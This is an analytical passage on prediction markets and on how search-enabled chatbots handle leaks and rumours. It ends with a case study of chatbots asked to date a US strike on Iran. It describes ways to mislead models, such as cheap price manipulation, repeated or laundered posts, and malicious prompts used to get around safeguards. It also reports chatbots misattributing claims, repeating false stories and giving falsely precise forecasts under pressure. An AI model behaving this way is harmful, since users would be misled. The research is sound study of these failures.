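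Market prices became more accurate in the hours before the first report. Six hours before it, 64% of the events were priced at 50 cents or more, and in the last minute 78% were. Part of this rise may be a dating error, if the researchers missed some earlier reports. Otherwise, a chatbot user would have had to ask within a few hours of a strike to benefit.

This is compatible with a lot of insider trading. An insider profits by buying before the price rises, and the six accounts could buy the Iran contract for as little as 10 cents only because most traders still thought a strike by that date was unlikely. Large insider profits suggest that the price did not yet reflect the secret when the insiders bought.

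### Whether and when

The price of a single contract mixes up two questions: whether an event will happen and when. On 21 February 2026, Polymarket's contract on a US strike on Iran by 28 February traded at 0.20. The contract for 31 March traded at 0.63 and the one for 31 December at 0.75. Contracts like these on one event with different deadlines form a *deadline ladder*. Subtracting each price from the next gives a forecast of the date:

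| When the strike happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 28 February | 0.20 |
| 1 to 31 March | 0.43 |
| 1 April to 31 December | 0.12 |
| Not by 31 December | 0.25 |

(The real ladder had more deadlines, but three are enough to show the method.) Fan and colleagues write the probability of a strike by date *d* as

F(d) = π × G(d)

Here π is the price for the last deadline, which is the probability that the event happens by then. G(*d*) is the probability that it happens by *d*, given that it happens by the last deadline. In this case π is 0.75, and G for 28 February is 0.20/0.75, or about 0.27.

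They then use the log score, which is the logarithm, to base 2, of the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened. A perfect score is zero, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the score splits exactly into a "whether" part and a "when" part. The strike came on 28 February, so:

log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27  
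−2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

Traders were nearly right that there would be a strike, and most of the score they lost was because of its date, but they did have some idea of the timing. If they had known only that a strike by the end of the year was 75% likely, with the same chance on every remaining day, they would have put the chance of a strike by 28 February at about 3%. They put it at 20%, which improves their score by 2.7 bits, each bit being a doubling of the probability.

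On other days, prices were just as high for dates that passed without a strike. In mid-January, the contract for 31 January had reached 0.78. The day before the strike, the 28 February contract was down to 0.07, so a model that searched for it then would have found a reason not to expect an attack the next day.

Across 282 ladders, Fan and colleagues found that a day's prices contained on average 0.25 bits of information about whether the event would happen and 0.04 bits about when. Only about one eighth of the information concerned timing, and the estimate is uncertain enough that the true share could be zero. Almost all of it came from days when prices already implied that the event was more likely than not. On the day before the first report, the ladder implied a date for 42 events, and that date was typically 18 days too late.

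A chatbot that quotes the price for the wrong deadline can mislead even if the price is sound. On 21 February, someone who asked about a strike within the week and got the 31 March price would have read 63% instead of 20%. Reading the prices for all the deadlines together helps a little. When Fan and colleagues set their warnings to catch half of the events due within seven days, 26.5% of the warnings based on all the deadlines were right, against 21.1% of those based on single contracts.

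They also tested whether tracking particular accounts improves forecasts. They supplemented current prices with the previous day's purchases by new accounts, the largest accounts and accounts with a record of profitable timing. None of these additions improved forecasts of whether an event would happen within one or three days. This seems at first to contradict the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, which identifies suspicious wallets and warns that foreign intelligence services could do the same.

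The two results are about different things. If an insider's purchase has already moved the price, counting the purchase again adds no information. Fan and colleagues took one snapshot a day, at midnight UTC, so they would miss a bet placed after midnight on a strike the same day. They also averaged over all their ladders, so a few insiders would barely affect the result. Their result is evidence against treating every big bet from a new account as a warning, but it leaves open whether the 152 wallets belonged to people with inside knowledge.

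### A score for leaks

Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposes a way to measure how much of a contract's movement came before the news. The Information Leakage Score is

ILS = (price at the first public news − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

where the final price is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the Corvane contract opens at 0.20 and has reached 0.45 when Alderby announces the deal, the score is 0.25/0.80, or 0.31. Just under a third of the movement came before the announcement.

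Despite its name, the score cannot distinguish a leak from an inference based on public facts. If traders had followed Alderby's jet and worked out that a deal was likely, the price could also have risen to 0.45, and the score would again be 0.31.

Nechepurenko reports further failures. A contract that opens at 0.94 and rises to 0.996 before the news scores 0.056/0.060, or 0.93, although its price barely moved. He therefore restricts the score to contracts that open between 0.10 and 0.90. In a pilot, he compared 725 contracts on political, corporate and similar events with 683 others, mostly on sport and similar subjects, where he expected less inside trading. More of the second group had positive scores. He had assumed that the news broke 24 hours before each contract was settled, but political news often breaks days before settlement, so the score covered the wrong period.

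Finding out exactly when news became public is laborious, but it can change which trades count as early. For one contract, eight of the fifteen wallets that had seemed to buy early had actually first traded after the news was public.

*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (Nechepurenko, 2026) reports a larger trial, with little more success. Only 88 of its 12,708 contracts could be scored, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when Nechepurenko shifted the assumed time of the event. He also tried the method on 32 contracts from publicly reported episodes of suspected inside trading. It worked for only one, on the approval of Bitcoin funds, which scored 0.012, or practically no leakage. Many of the others depended on how words like "strike" or "custody" were interpreted, which made it hard to say exactly when the event had occurred.

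Deadlines also distort the score, because the price of a contract tends to fall as days pass without the event. The 28 February contract on Iran stood at 0.20 a week before the strike and 0.17 when Magamyman began to buy. Over that period the formula gives (0.17 − 0.20)/(1 − 0.20), or −0.04. A score designed to detect leaks was therefore slightly negative when some of the most suspicious bets on record began. Nechepurenko has tried subtracting the expected decline from the score, which helped for some kinds of contract and not for others.

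### What a price can and cannot leak

A price can leak the answer only to a question that someone has listed. The US Air Force sent out decoy bombers before the strike in June 2025, and no yes-or-no contract on whether there would be a strike could have revealed the decoy plan. In this respect, prices are much safer for someone keeping a secret than the banker's post or the exposed Budget file.

Exchanges list many contracts on the dates of events. The more precise the date, the lower the price and the larger the profit for someone who knows it. In a sample of contracts on Israeli attacks on Yemen in September 2025, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that a "yes" cost an average of 10 cents for a single day and 43 cents for periods longer than a week. At those prices, a correct $1,000 bet earns $9,000 on the single day and about $1,300 on the longer period. Insiders who know the date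 therefore have the most reason to bet on single-day contracts, which would reveal it.

A price also does not show why it moved. In December 2025, traders bet through one contract on whether a politician would be named in a release of US government files. A photograph of the politician had already come out, and traders disagreed about whether it counted under the contract's rules. Nechepurenko reports that the price dropped from 0.53 to 0.22 on 20 December and was back at 0.53 the next day. A chatbot that retrieved the lower price might have told its user that the politician had become much less likely to be named, when the only doubt was about how to interpret the contract's wording.

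A high price is not evidence of a leak. Traders anticipated all 51 central-bank decisions, but they can predict most of those from inflation figures and the banks' own statements.

### Moving a price on purpose

Anyone with money can also push a price to mislead the people who read it. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the cost of doing this by measuring how far Polymarket prices usually move for each dollar traded. In the markets where they could detect an effect, a five-percentage-point move typically went with $21,773 of one-sided trading. The figure was under $7,000 for culture contracts and about $110,000 for sport.

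The real cost is lower, because the money buys contracts that the trader can resell. If someone spends $21,773 pushing a price steadily from 40 to 45 cents, they pay an average of 42.5 cents per contract. If the price then falls back and they sell at 40 cents, they lose about $1,300. Traders can also move the price with wash trades, which are sham trades that leave their positions unchanged. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the markets they studied as wash trades.

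In theory, better-informed traders correct a false price by trading against it for profit. Ibrahim and Zaki cite experiments in which trades intended to move prices did so, and the prices did not quickly return to their earlier levels.

A false price matters only if somebody repeats it, and journalists seldom do. Ibrahim and Zaki matched trades from 2024 and 2025 with 6,990 news articles. Only about 1.4% of sharp, one-sided price movements led to a mention of that market's odds within a week. In the least prominent fifth of markets, a five-point movement cost about $5,000 and reached the news 0.55% of the time. In the most prominent fifth, it cost about $57,000 and reached the news 6.9% of the time. Dividing cost by frequency gives $0.7 million to $1 million per movement that reaches the news, whatever the market's prominence. A political campaign or a government could afford that, but most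 pranksters could not.

That protection depends on editors ignoring obscure markets, but a chatbot may not. A user's question about a minor court case or a small company's merger may prompt a search that finds the one contract on the subject, however little money is behind it. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If it happens often, the cost of misleading a chatbot's users about a small event would be closer to $5,000 than to $1 million, and the buyer would get most of it back.

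## How a model turns a rumour into an answer

A search about an obscure merger may return a market price, but it mostly returns text. Grok, like Claude, can search several times before it answers. In the process, a model can restate an anonymous post as plain fact without making any single glaring error.

Suppose someone asks Grok at four o'clock on 12 March, "When will Alderby announce its takeover of Corvane?" The banker's post was taken down hours ago, but several other accounts have repeated the date it gave, 20 March.

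### Writing the query

The model chooses its own search terms, and xAI warns that results vary for this reason. The user's question assumes a takeover. If Grok searches for "Alderby Corvane takeover date", it will mostly find posts by people who assume the same, because people who haven't heard the rumour don't write about it.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) gives an example of this error. In a test dated 8 August 2026, the researchers asked GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Luna searched PayPal's website for Chriss's name and the job title. It got 18 results, opened none of them, and answered yes, citing an outdated article on the site. Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier, but a search for Chriss's name was likely to return old pages.

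The language of the question can matter too. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* describes an AI-generated video of falling missiles that users asked Grok about during the 2026 war with Iran. In English, Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel and gave a date. In Arabic, it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza. Both answers were wrong. ASL19 chose its cases rather than sampling them, so they don't show how often this happens.

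### Ranking the results

xAI offers developers one tool for searching X and another, described in xAI's *Web Search*, for the web in general. They differ in ways that affect rumours:

| | Search on X | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Finds posts almost as soon as they appear | Usually finds a page only after a search service has stored it |
| Filter by source | Up to 20 accounts | Up to five websites |
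| Filter by date | Yes, by whole days | No documented setting |
| Author | An account name, often a pseudonym | A website, and sometimes a named writer |

Keyword searches on X return either the "Latest" or the "Top" posts. xAI does not explain how it selects the "Top" posts, but on X itself they tend to have many likes, replies and reposts. Developers can also search for popular posts directly. ATXP's *X Live Search*, a tool built on xAI's search, gives an example prompt for finding posts with at least 100 likes. Few people saw the banker's post in its half hour online, so a search like that would probably miss it and find a popular account that repeated it. The user would then get the correct date, but from that account instead of the banker.

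A developer can exclude accounts they distrust. According to xAI, however, the filters apply to keyword and semantic searches but not when Grok fetches a whole thread, so an excluded account's reply can still reach the model. The developers' version of the tool also ignores images unless someone turns on that feature, so by default it would read a typed copy of the banker's deleted post but not a screenshot.

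If the filters leave no matching posts, Grok may answer anyway, without citations, as Nous Research's *X (Twitter) Search* warns developers.

Web search usually gives a better idea of who published something, because a newspaper's web address is harder to fake than an account name. Search filters vary by provider. According to OpenAI's *Web search* documentation, developers can filter by lists of up to 100 websites and restrict the model to stored pages instead of live ones. A page's rank in ordinary search results doesn't reliably predict whether an AI answer will use it. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an audit of the AI summaries above Google's search results, found that they select their sources independently of Google's ranking.

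### Reading snippets instead of pages

A search tool typically returns a list of pages, each with a short extract called a snippet. The model can then open a page or answer from the snippets. Suppose a newsletter's headline is "Alderby to buy Corvane on 20 March", and its fourth paragraph explains that the date comes from an anonymous post. The snippet would probably contain the headline but not the explanation.

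Walters and colleagues tested models on 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as which club a footballer plays for. When Luna searched the web with its normal tool, it opened no page in 53.6% of cases. The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the same ten search results for each fact. Of the answers based only on snippets, 6.4% were out of date, compared with 1.3% of the answers that cited a page the model had opened. The cited page contradicted 6.4% of the snippet-only answers and 2.3% of the answers that cited an opened page.

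Part of that gap may come from the models rather than the snippets, since the weakest model also opened the fewest pages. In a smaller but more convincing test, Gemma-4-31b, an open-weight model from Google, endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about sport when it had to find the right page itself. It opened no page in any of those 14 cases, and it endorsed none of the claims when the researchers put the page into the prompt. Most answers in the study were correct, and outdated facts are not rumours, but a model that doesn't open a page can miss a caveat further down as easily as a correction.

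### Weighing the sources

Models treat some sources as more credible than others. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting statements about invented people, places and organisations, each attributed to an invented source. The models generally favoured government bodies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. They also favoured social media accounts with more followers.

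This ranking should protect users against anonymous rumours, but repetition overturned it. When the statement from a single social media account appeared twice, all the models preferred it to the government's. They still preferred the government's statement when the researchers attributed one copy of the rival statement to two accounts, so repeating the text was more persuasive than adding a supporter. Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The models were fairly small by current standards and had to choose an answer without reasoning first.

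According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model may also give a claim more or less weight based on its supposed source, even if nothing authenticates that source. A post that begins "I'm a banker on this deal" may therefore carry more weight, even if a banker didn't write it.

### Counting one post three times

Say that, before searching, the chance of an Alderby deal this month is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Grok then finds three posts about it, each of which is three times as likely to appear if the deal is real as if it isn't. If the three writers found out independently, the ratios multiply:

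(1/19) × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27/19, or about 59%

If two of them simply copied the third, their posts add nothing:

(1/19) × 3 = 3/19, or about 14%

In an intermediate case, the two copiers also checked the flight records of Alderby's jet. Each of their posts might then multiply the odds by 1.5, and the chance would be about 26%. So the number of posts matters much less than how the writers got their information, which is often unclear from the posts.

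Copying is common even in professional news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the genuine matches they checked came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication. The true share is probably higher, because their software caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that a language model had reworded.

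They also gave four models false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model, accepted 6% of the claims when the prompt contained one report, and 71% when it contained three identical reports from different invented outlets. Another small model, phi4, went from 21% to 90%. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three, so they were not adding up evidence as in the calculation above.

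Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the claims backed by three identical reports, but none when a note explained that all three were reprints of one story. It accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, and still accepted 36% when a note explained that they were rewrites of one story. People on X often put a rumour in their own words, so their posts are more like the rewrites than the reprints.

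Newer models can weigh related reports almost perfectly when told how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) told models which reports shared a source and how closely those reports depended on one another. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right, but Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave three copies of one report the weight of 2.9 independent reports. Telling a model to count each source only once is not a safe remedy, because it made Opus and Sol less accurate when several reports from one source contained separate information.

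A model searching the live web has to work out for itself which pages copied others. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested this with 100 invented claims, giving models five pages per claim that all went back to one weak source, such as a forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven of the twelve models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. These included GPT-4o and several other older or cheaper models, and the worst of them usually justified their answers by citing agreement among several sources. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models presented the claim as established in at most 5% of cases, while still accepting most claims that had good independent sources.

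Some of that caution depended on wording that showed the source was weak. Jiao and colleagues therefore rewrote every page in the same neutral style, so that only the citations between pages showed their shared origin. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then accepted 53 of 100 claims and Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 68, nearly as many as when the pages had two independent origins. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 clearly changed their answers based on the citations. The Corvane rumour would be harder still to judge, since the banker did not claim to be guessing and people who repeat a post on X often don't link to it.

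### Losing the source in a summary

Research systems often use one model to read the pages and another to write the answer from the first model's notes. Suppose the notes on the Corvane posts begin as "an anonymous account claims that Alderby will announce on 20 March". Shortening may reduce them to "Alderby plans to announce on 20 March", which leaves the second model with no sign that the claim is a rumour.

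Jiao and colleagues measured this kind of loss. When they asked GPT-4o directly about the sourcing of their 100 weak claims, it identified the problem in 97. But when it had to answer from its own summary, without the pages, it called 76 of the claims established. The summaries did not reliably include a warning about the sourcing. Attaching GPT-4o's verdict on the sourcing to the summary as a separate label reduced the 76 to 3.

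A label's usefulness depends on how accurately it describes the sources. When a weaker model wrote the labels and wrongly marked sources as independent, the models that received those labels called the claim established in 159 of 164 cases.

Using several models doesn't necessarily help either, because agents that read the same posts are no more independent than the people who copied the banker. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents that shared one feed accepted rumours more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or left the decision to a judge model that could see the original material.

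### Adding the citations

xAI's *Citations* documentation distinguishes between a list of every address Grok came across while searching, including those it didn't use, and the numbered links in the text of an answer. The model decides when and where to put these links. Like Anthropic's citations, they don't show who first made the claim, although they look like a record of provenance. OpenAI also distinguishes between the links in an answer, which cover only the most relevant pages, and a fuller list of sources that developers can request.

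The answer about Corvane might therefore link to three accounts that copied the banker, and all three links would support it.

Researchers have mostly measured the simpler problem of whether the cited page supports the answer at all. In the audit of Google's AI summaries, nearly one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, looked at news answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers in 14 languages. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious problems with sourcing. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of poor sourcing. The broadcasters have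 an interest in being properly credited for their work, but they also found major factual errors in 20% of the answers.

Sometimes an answer credits a source that never made the claim. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a question to Meta AI about Ukrainian soldiers who had supposedly stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian websites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end.

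### How false rumours get through

Live search made chatbots more willing to answer questions about the news, but at first it made their answers less reliable. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, regularly tests leading chatbots on ten false claims that are spreading online. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the chatbots repeated false claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, they went from refusing 31% of questions to refusing none, which The Decoder links to the addition of real-time search. In January 2026, the chatbots repeated false claims just over 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

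These rates probably overstate the danger to an ordinary user. NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways, including a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Dataconomy, *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses*, 2025).

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access a neutral and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. They left out the malicious prompts. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six rejected the premise. The chatbots also let false stories go entirely unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did.

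But fact-checkers had already examined all of these stories, so a chatbot could find their conclusions. Nobody can fact-check the Corvane rumour in the same way, because the people who know the truth have promised to keep quiet and companies in merger talks usually decline to comment. NPR cites Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, who found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Most rumours about secrets fit that description, so chatbots may well do worse on them than on NPR's questions.

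A chatbot can still be honest about its sources. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. A similar answer about Corvane, saying that the date comes from anonymous posts and that neither company has confirmed it, would be accurate whether or not the rumour was true.

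Without such a warning, a true leak and a false rumour can produce the same answer. Metales and colleagues found that the models in their study accepted true and false claims about invented people at nearly the same rate, because the models had little information besides the reports. If a prankster had made up the date of 20 March and posted it in the banker's words, Grok would have had the same text.

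The answer can also become new evidence for the rumour. According to ASL19, people often took Grok's wrong answers about the war as confirmation and shared them. Grok's replies on X are also posts, so a later search could return one of them alongside the posts it was based on.

People then notice and share the answers about rumours that turned out to be true, which makes a model that overestimates rumours look better than it is. Imagine 22 merger rumours like this one, each resting on one post and two copies. If 14% is the right estimate, about 3 of the deals are real. A model that counts the copies as independent gives every rumour a 59% chance and gets an average Brier score of 0.32, where lower is better. That is worse than always answering 50%. A model that gives every rumour a 14% chance scores 0.12. But on the three real deals alone, the first model scores 0.17 and the second scores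 0.75.

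## The chatbot that named the date of the strike on Iran

On 19 February 2026 Donald Trump gave Iran about 10 to 15 days to make a deal. American forces were gathering in the region, and the two governments were due to hold talks in Geneva on Thursday 26 February. The day before the talks, The Jerusalem Post published an exercise in which it asked four chatbots when the United States would attack.

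The paper asked each chatbot to consider all factors and "tell me exactly what day the US will attack Iran", then pressed each one to narrow its answer. It said it was testing how models behave under pressure, not predicting an attack.

| Chatbot | First answer | After more prompting or a longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 28 February | 28 February |
| ChatGPT | 1 March | 3 March |
| Gemini | A list of possible triggers, without a date | Evening of 4 March to evening of 6 March |
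| Claude | Refusal to name a date | 7 or 8 March |

Claude first answered that any specific date would be made up. When pressed again, it added that even the decision-makers did not know yet. It later gave a 40% to 45% chance of a limited strike followed by renewed diplomacy. It then named early to mid-March as the riskiest period, and settled on one weekend after that. Gemini added that an attack would "almost certainly" begin at night, when stealth bombers and cruise missiles are harder to see.

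Grok forecast a limited American strike and tied the date to the outcome of the Geneva talks. The second run used a test version, Grok 4.20, which worked with four agents at once. Its answer began with a warning that nobody could be certain, then gave the same date, assuming the talks brought no breakthrough. It also listed events that could move the date, such as a stopgap deal or political resistance in Washington.

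The Jerusalem Post observed that the models gave more specific answers when pressed, although nothing in the real world had become clearer. The OECD's *AI Models Pressured to Predict US Strike Date on Iran*, an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, classed the exercise as a hazard because people might misread or misuse such forecasts.

### After the strike

The Geneva talks ended without a deal, and the United States and Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of Saturday 28 February. Within minutes, people online were saying that Grok had predicted the date. The Jerusalem Post disagreed: "It guessed, and the guess matched." The paper argued that a tense news cycle leaves only a few plausible dates, and that one model happened to pick the right one. It thought the claim had spread so fast because Grok is part of X, where people already share breaking news and screenshots.

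The paper also said that no chatbot had seen classified planning. That is probably true, but Grok could have read a post by someone who had. The same article cites an Israeli official who said planners had set the date weeks in advance, in which case there was a secret to leak.

Grok was right about the day and the talks but wrong about the scale. The attack was a joint operation rather than a limited American strike. It killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day and started a war.

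### How likely was a lucky hit?

Together the chatbots named eight of the nine days from 28 February to 8 March. The ninth, Monday 2 March, fell within a "danger window" that ChatGPT had given along with its first date. People could have credited ChatGPT with foresight if the strike had come on 3 March, or Gemini if it had come on 5 March.

Market prices give a rough idea of how likely it was that one of the four would be right. On 25 February the tracking website *US Strikes Iran By...?* (2026) showed Polymarket's odds of a strike as 10% by 28 February, 47% by 15 March and 61% by 31 March. Daily Market Pulse's *The Three-Day Iran Strike Clock* (2026) gives that day's price for a strike by 26 February as 2.5 cents. It also gives 10.5 cents for a deadline it calls Friday, which seems to be the contract for Saturday the 28th. If the chance was the same on each day between two deadlines, then:

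28 February: (10.5 − 2.5)/2 = 4%  
Each day from 1 to 15 March: (47 − 10)/15 ≈ 2.5%  
The seven days in March that a chatbot named: about 17%  
All eight days: about 21%

So Grok had about a 1 in 25 chance of being right, but the chance that at least one chatbot would be right was about 1 in 5. If we assume a strike by the end of March, the second figure rises to about 1 in 3.

These estimates assume that the prices were good probabilities and that the chatbots knew nothing the traders didn't. The assumption about equal days matters less for Grok's date, because prices from two days earlier give a similar result. bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026) reported a 13% chance of a strike by 27 February, and Daily Market Pulse's *Iran Strike Odds Explode on $2.6M Volume* (2026) put the contract for the 28th at 17.5 cents, a difference of 4.5 percentage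 points.

The 21% counts both of ChatGPT's dates. Counting only each chatbot's final answer would lower it to about 19%, but someone looking for a successful prediction would be very unlikely to ignore ChatGPT's first date.

### What public events suggested

Public information had narrowed the likely dates, so naming the right one need not have depended on luck alone. Trump's deadline would run out between 1 and 6 March, and an attack before Thursday's talks would have been surprising. Hammerhead Intelligence's *When Weekend Means Wartime* (2026), a newsletter for traders, said on 24 February that American forces could be ready by the weekend. A forecaster who expected the talks to fail could therefore have chosen the first weekend after them. The American strike on Iran in June 2025 and the operation in Venezuela in January 2026 had also been on Saturdays, though nobody knows whether Grok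 took this into account.

Other public facts pointed to a later date. Reuters had reported that the timing was unclear, and a senior American official had told the agency that not all the forces would be in place until mid-March. The other three chatbots, which could find the same news, all chose dates in March. Someone following public events could have narrowed the date to a couple of weeks, but not to the 28th.

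Grok's mistake about the scale of the strike suggests that it got its general picture from the news. Anonymous officials had spent days telling reporters that Trump was considering a limited strike, and Trump then publicly acknowledged it. Grok's forecast matched this public version and not the secret plan. Grok could still have found the date in a post that contained nothing else about the plan.

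The news contained inside information. For example, one of Trump's advisers had told Axios that there was a 90% chance of military action within weeks. Trump's aides may have approved some such remarks to put pressure on Iran, and other remarks may have been leaks. An inference from that week's news therefore relied partly on what insiders had chosen to tell reporters.

### What the market odds suggested

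Grok could also have looked up the odds. Besides the deadline contracts, Accrue's *US next strikes Iran on...?* lists a Polymarket contract for each day of February, including the 28th.

The prices implied that a strike by 28 February was unlikely. But the 28th was a sensible choice for someone who had to name one day, because its implied probability was about 4%, compared with an average of 2.5% for each day in the first half of March. Alternatively, Grok may simply have found the heavily traded contract on a strike "by February 28" and treated its deadline as the expected date. The Jerusalem Post published nothing that shows whether Grok looked at Polymarket.

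If Grok did use the odds, those odds probably did not reflect an insider's knowledge of the date. The six suspicious accounts that Mitts and Ofir describe bet only after Grok had answered. Hammerhead Intelligence noticed five accounts that had built up more than $90,000 in bets on the 28 February contract by the 24th, and called them informed, but gave no evidence for this. The contract also fell from 20 cents on 21 February to about 10 cents on the 25th, so traders were becoming less confident of a strike by the 28th when Grok chose that date.

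### Was there a date to leak?

A leaked post could have revealed the date only if someone had already chosen it, and published accounts differ on when that happened. On the day of the strike, an Israeli defence official told Reuters that the date had been "decided weeks ago" (*Israel's operation against Iran was coordinated with US, Israeli official says*, 2026). Israel Hayom's *Operation 'Lion's Roar'* (2026), published the same day, says that planners had settled the precise timing only in the preceding days.

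Later reporting mostly supports the view that the date was chosen late. In Axios' *U.S. and Israel delayed original Iran strike by a week, officials say* (2026), officials say the two countries prepared to attack on Saturday 21 February but postponed, partly because of bad weather. Axios' *The Trump-Netanyahu call that changed the Middle East* (2026) reports that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called Trump on 23 February. Netanyahu had learned that Khamenei and his advisers would meet on the morning of Saturday 28 February. Until this call, Trump had been leaning towards a strike but had not decided when. He gave the final order at 3.38 p.m. in Washington on Friday 27 February, about eleven hours before the bombs fell.

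*Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*, by the Reuters reporters Banco, Slattery and Lubell, describes another call less than 48 hours before the attack. By then Trump had approved the idea of an operation but not yet its date. Claude's first answer, that even the decision-makers did not know the day, was therefore close to the truth.

These accounts are compatible if the two armed forces had a date in mind that Trump had not yet accepted. The secret on 25 February would then have been something like a plan to strike that Saturday unless the Geneva talks went well. One Israeli official told Axios that Trump could have postponed the strike again if the talks had made serious progress.

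Grok's forecast had the same form, but that alone doesn't show that it drew on a leak, because a model can match a secret plan by reasoning from public facts. Gemini, for instance, expected a night attack. According to The New Arab's *CIA intel guided strikes that killed Iran supreme leader*, the planners had originally intended to strike at night, before they learned of Khamenei's morning meeting. Gemini had given ordinary military reasons for its answer, so there is no need to suppose that it had seen the plan.

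Many people were in a position to leak. The Jerusalem Post reported that members of Israel's restricted security cabinet had known about the planned operation for many weeks, and that senior officers from both countries had met many times to discuss it. But most members of the wider cabinet received final confirmation only on Friday morning, too late for a leak of that confirmation to have informed Grok's answer. If 28 February became the date only after the postponement, a leaker had just a few days to post it before Grok answered, and an older leak would probably have named the 21st.

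Nobody seems to have produced a post in which an insider named 28 February in advance. Even if one turned up, it would be hard to tell from a guess, since people were betting on every day of the month.

The match between Grok's date and the real one is only weak evidence of a leak. Suppose that there was a 2% chance that a genuine leak of the date was online and that Grok found it. Suppose also that Grok would then have been certain to name the 28th, and that without a leak it would have named that day one time in four. The match makes a leak four times as likely relative to the alternatives:

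(2/98) × 4 = 8/98, or about 8%

The 2% starting figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Starting at 20% would give 50%, but without a retrieved post, there is little reason to start that high. The simplest explanation is that public events, perhaps with some help from market odds, narrowed the choice to about two weeks, and Grok picked the right date by luck.

In June 2026, the US government revealed in a court filing that its armed forces use a version of Grok in their Maven targeting system, according to *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, an AFP report carried by Space War. Another theory is therefore that secret plans reached the public chatbot through the military one, though nothing in the report connects the two. Maven also ran on Claude at first, and Claude named the wrong weekend, which is some evidence against this theory.

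### The records that would decide it

xAI could probably settle most of this with three kinds of record. The first is the log of Grok's searches, which would show whether it looked for posts about a strike date or opened a page of market odds. The second is the text of everything those searches returned, with the time and author of each post. If no retrieved page or post named 28 February, a leaked post could not explain the answer. If one did, investigators could ask whether its author was likely to know.

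The third is a set of repeated runs, in which Grok would receive the same question and the same stored pages 20 times. If it named 28 February only twice, the published answer was mostly luck. If it named that date 19 times, something in the pages pointed to it, and researchers could look for it. The runs would need the stored pages because a search of today's web would find reports of the strike itself.

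xAI does not seem to have released any of these records, and The Jerusalem Post published summaries of the conversations without transcripts or search logs.

Grok's second run does little to show where the date came from. It used a different version of Grok, but one from the same company, and it drew on the same week's news. Two runs could easily give the same date whether it came from reasoning, a market page or a leaked post. The second run may also have had access to the first answer, and a transcript would show whether it did.

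### The forecasts that nobody shared

This seems to be the only well-documented case of a chatbot credited with foreseeing a secret military operation. A single success says little about skill, because nobody kept a list of the failures. Suppose that chatbots name a date in each of 50 separate crises, with a 4% chance of being right each time. The chance of at least one correct date is

1 − 0.96^50 ≈ 0.87

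So the chatbots would very probably make at least one impressive prediction, even though they would be wrong in about 48 of the 50 crises. People would share the correct date and forget the wrong ones.

Of Polymarket's 28 contracts for a strike on a single day in February, 27 ended in "no". Traders exchanged $3.5 million on the contract for 9 February, when no strike took place. Fan and colleagues found that the contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 60 cents at the end of January, much higher than it did later. Anyone who stopped expecting a strike as the price fell would have been wrong, as were the many people who had expected one in January.

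The other chatbots' mistakes also attracted little attention. The Jerusalem Post's follow-up listed all four forecasts and included Gemini's assumption about a night attack, but did not mention that the attack had come in the morning or that Grok had forecast only a limited strike.

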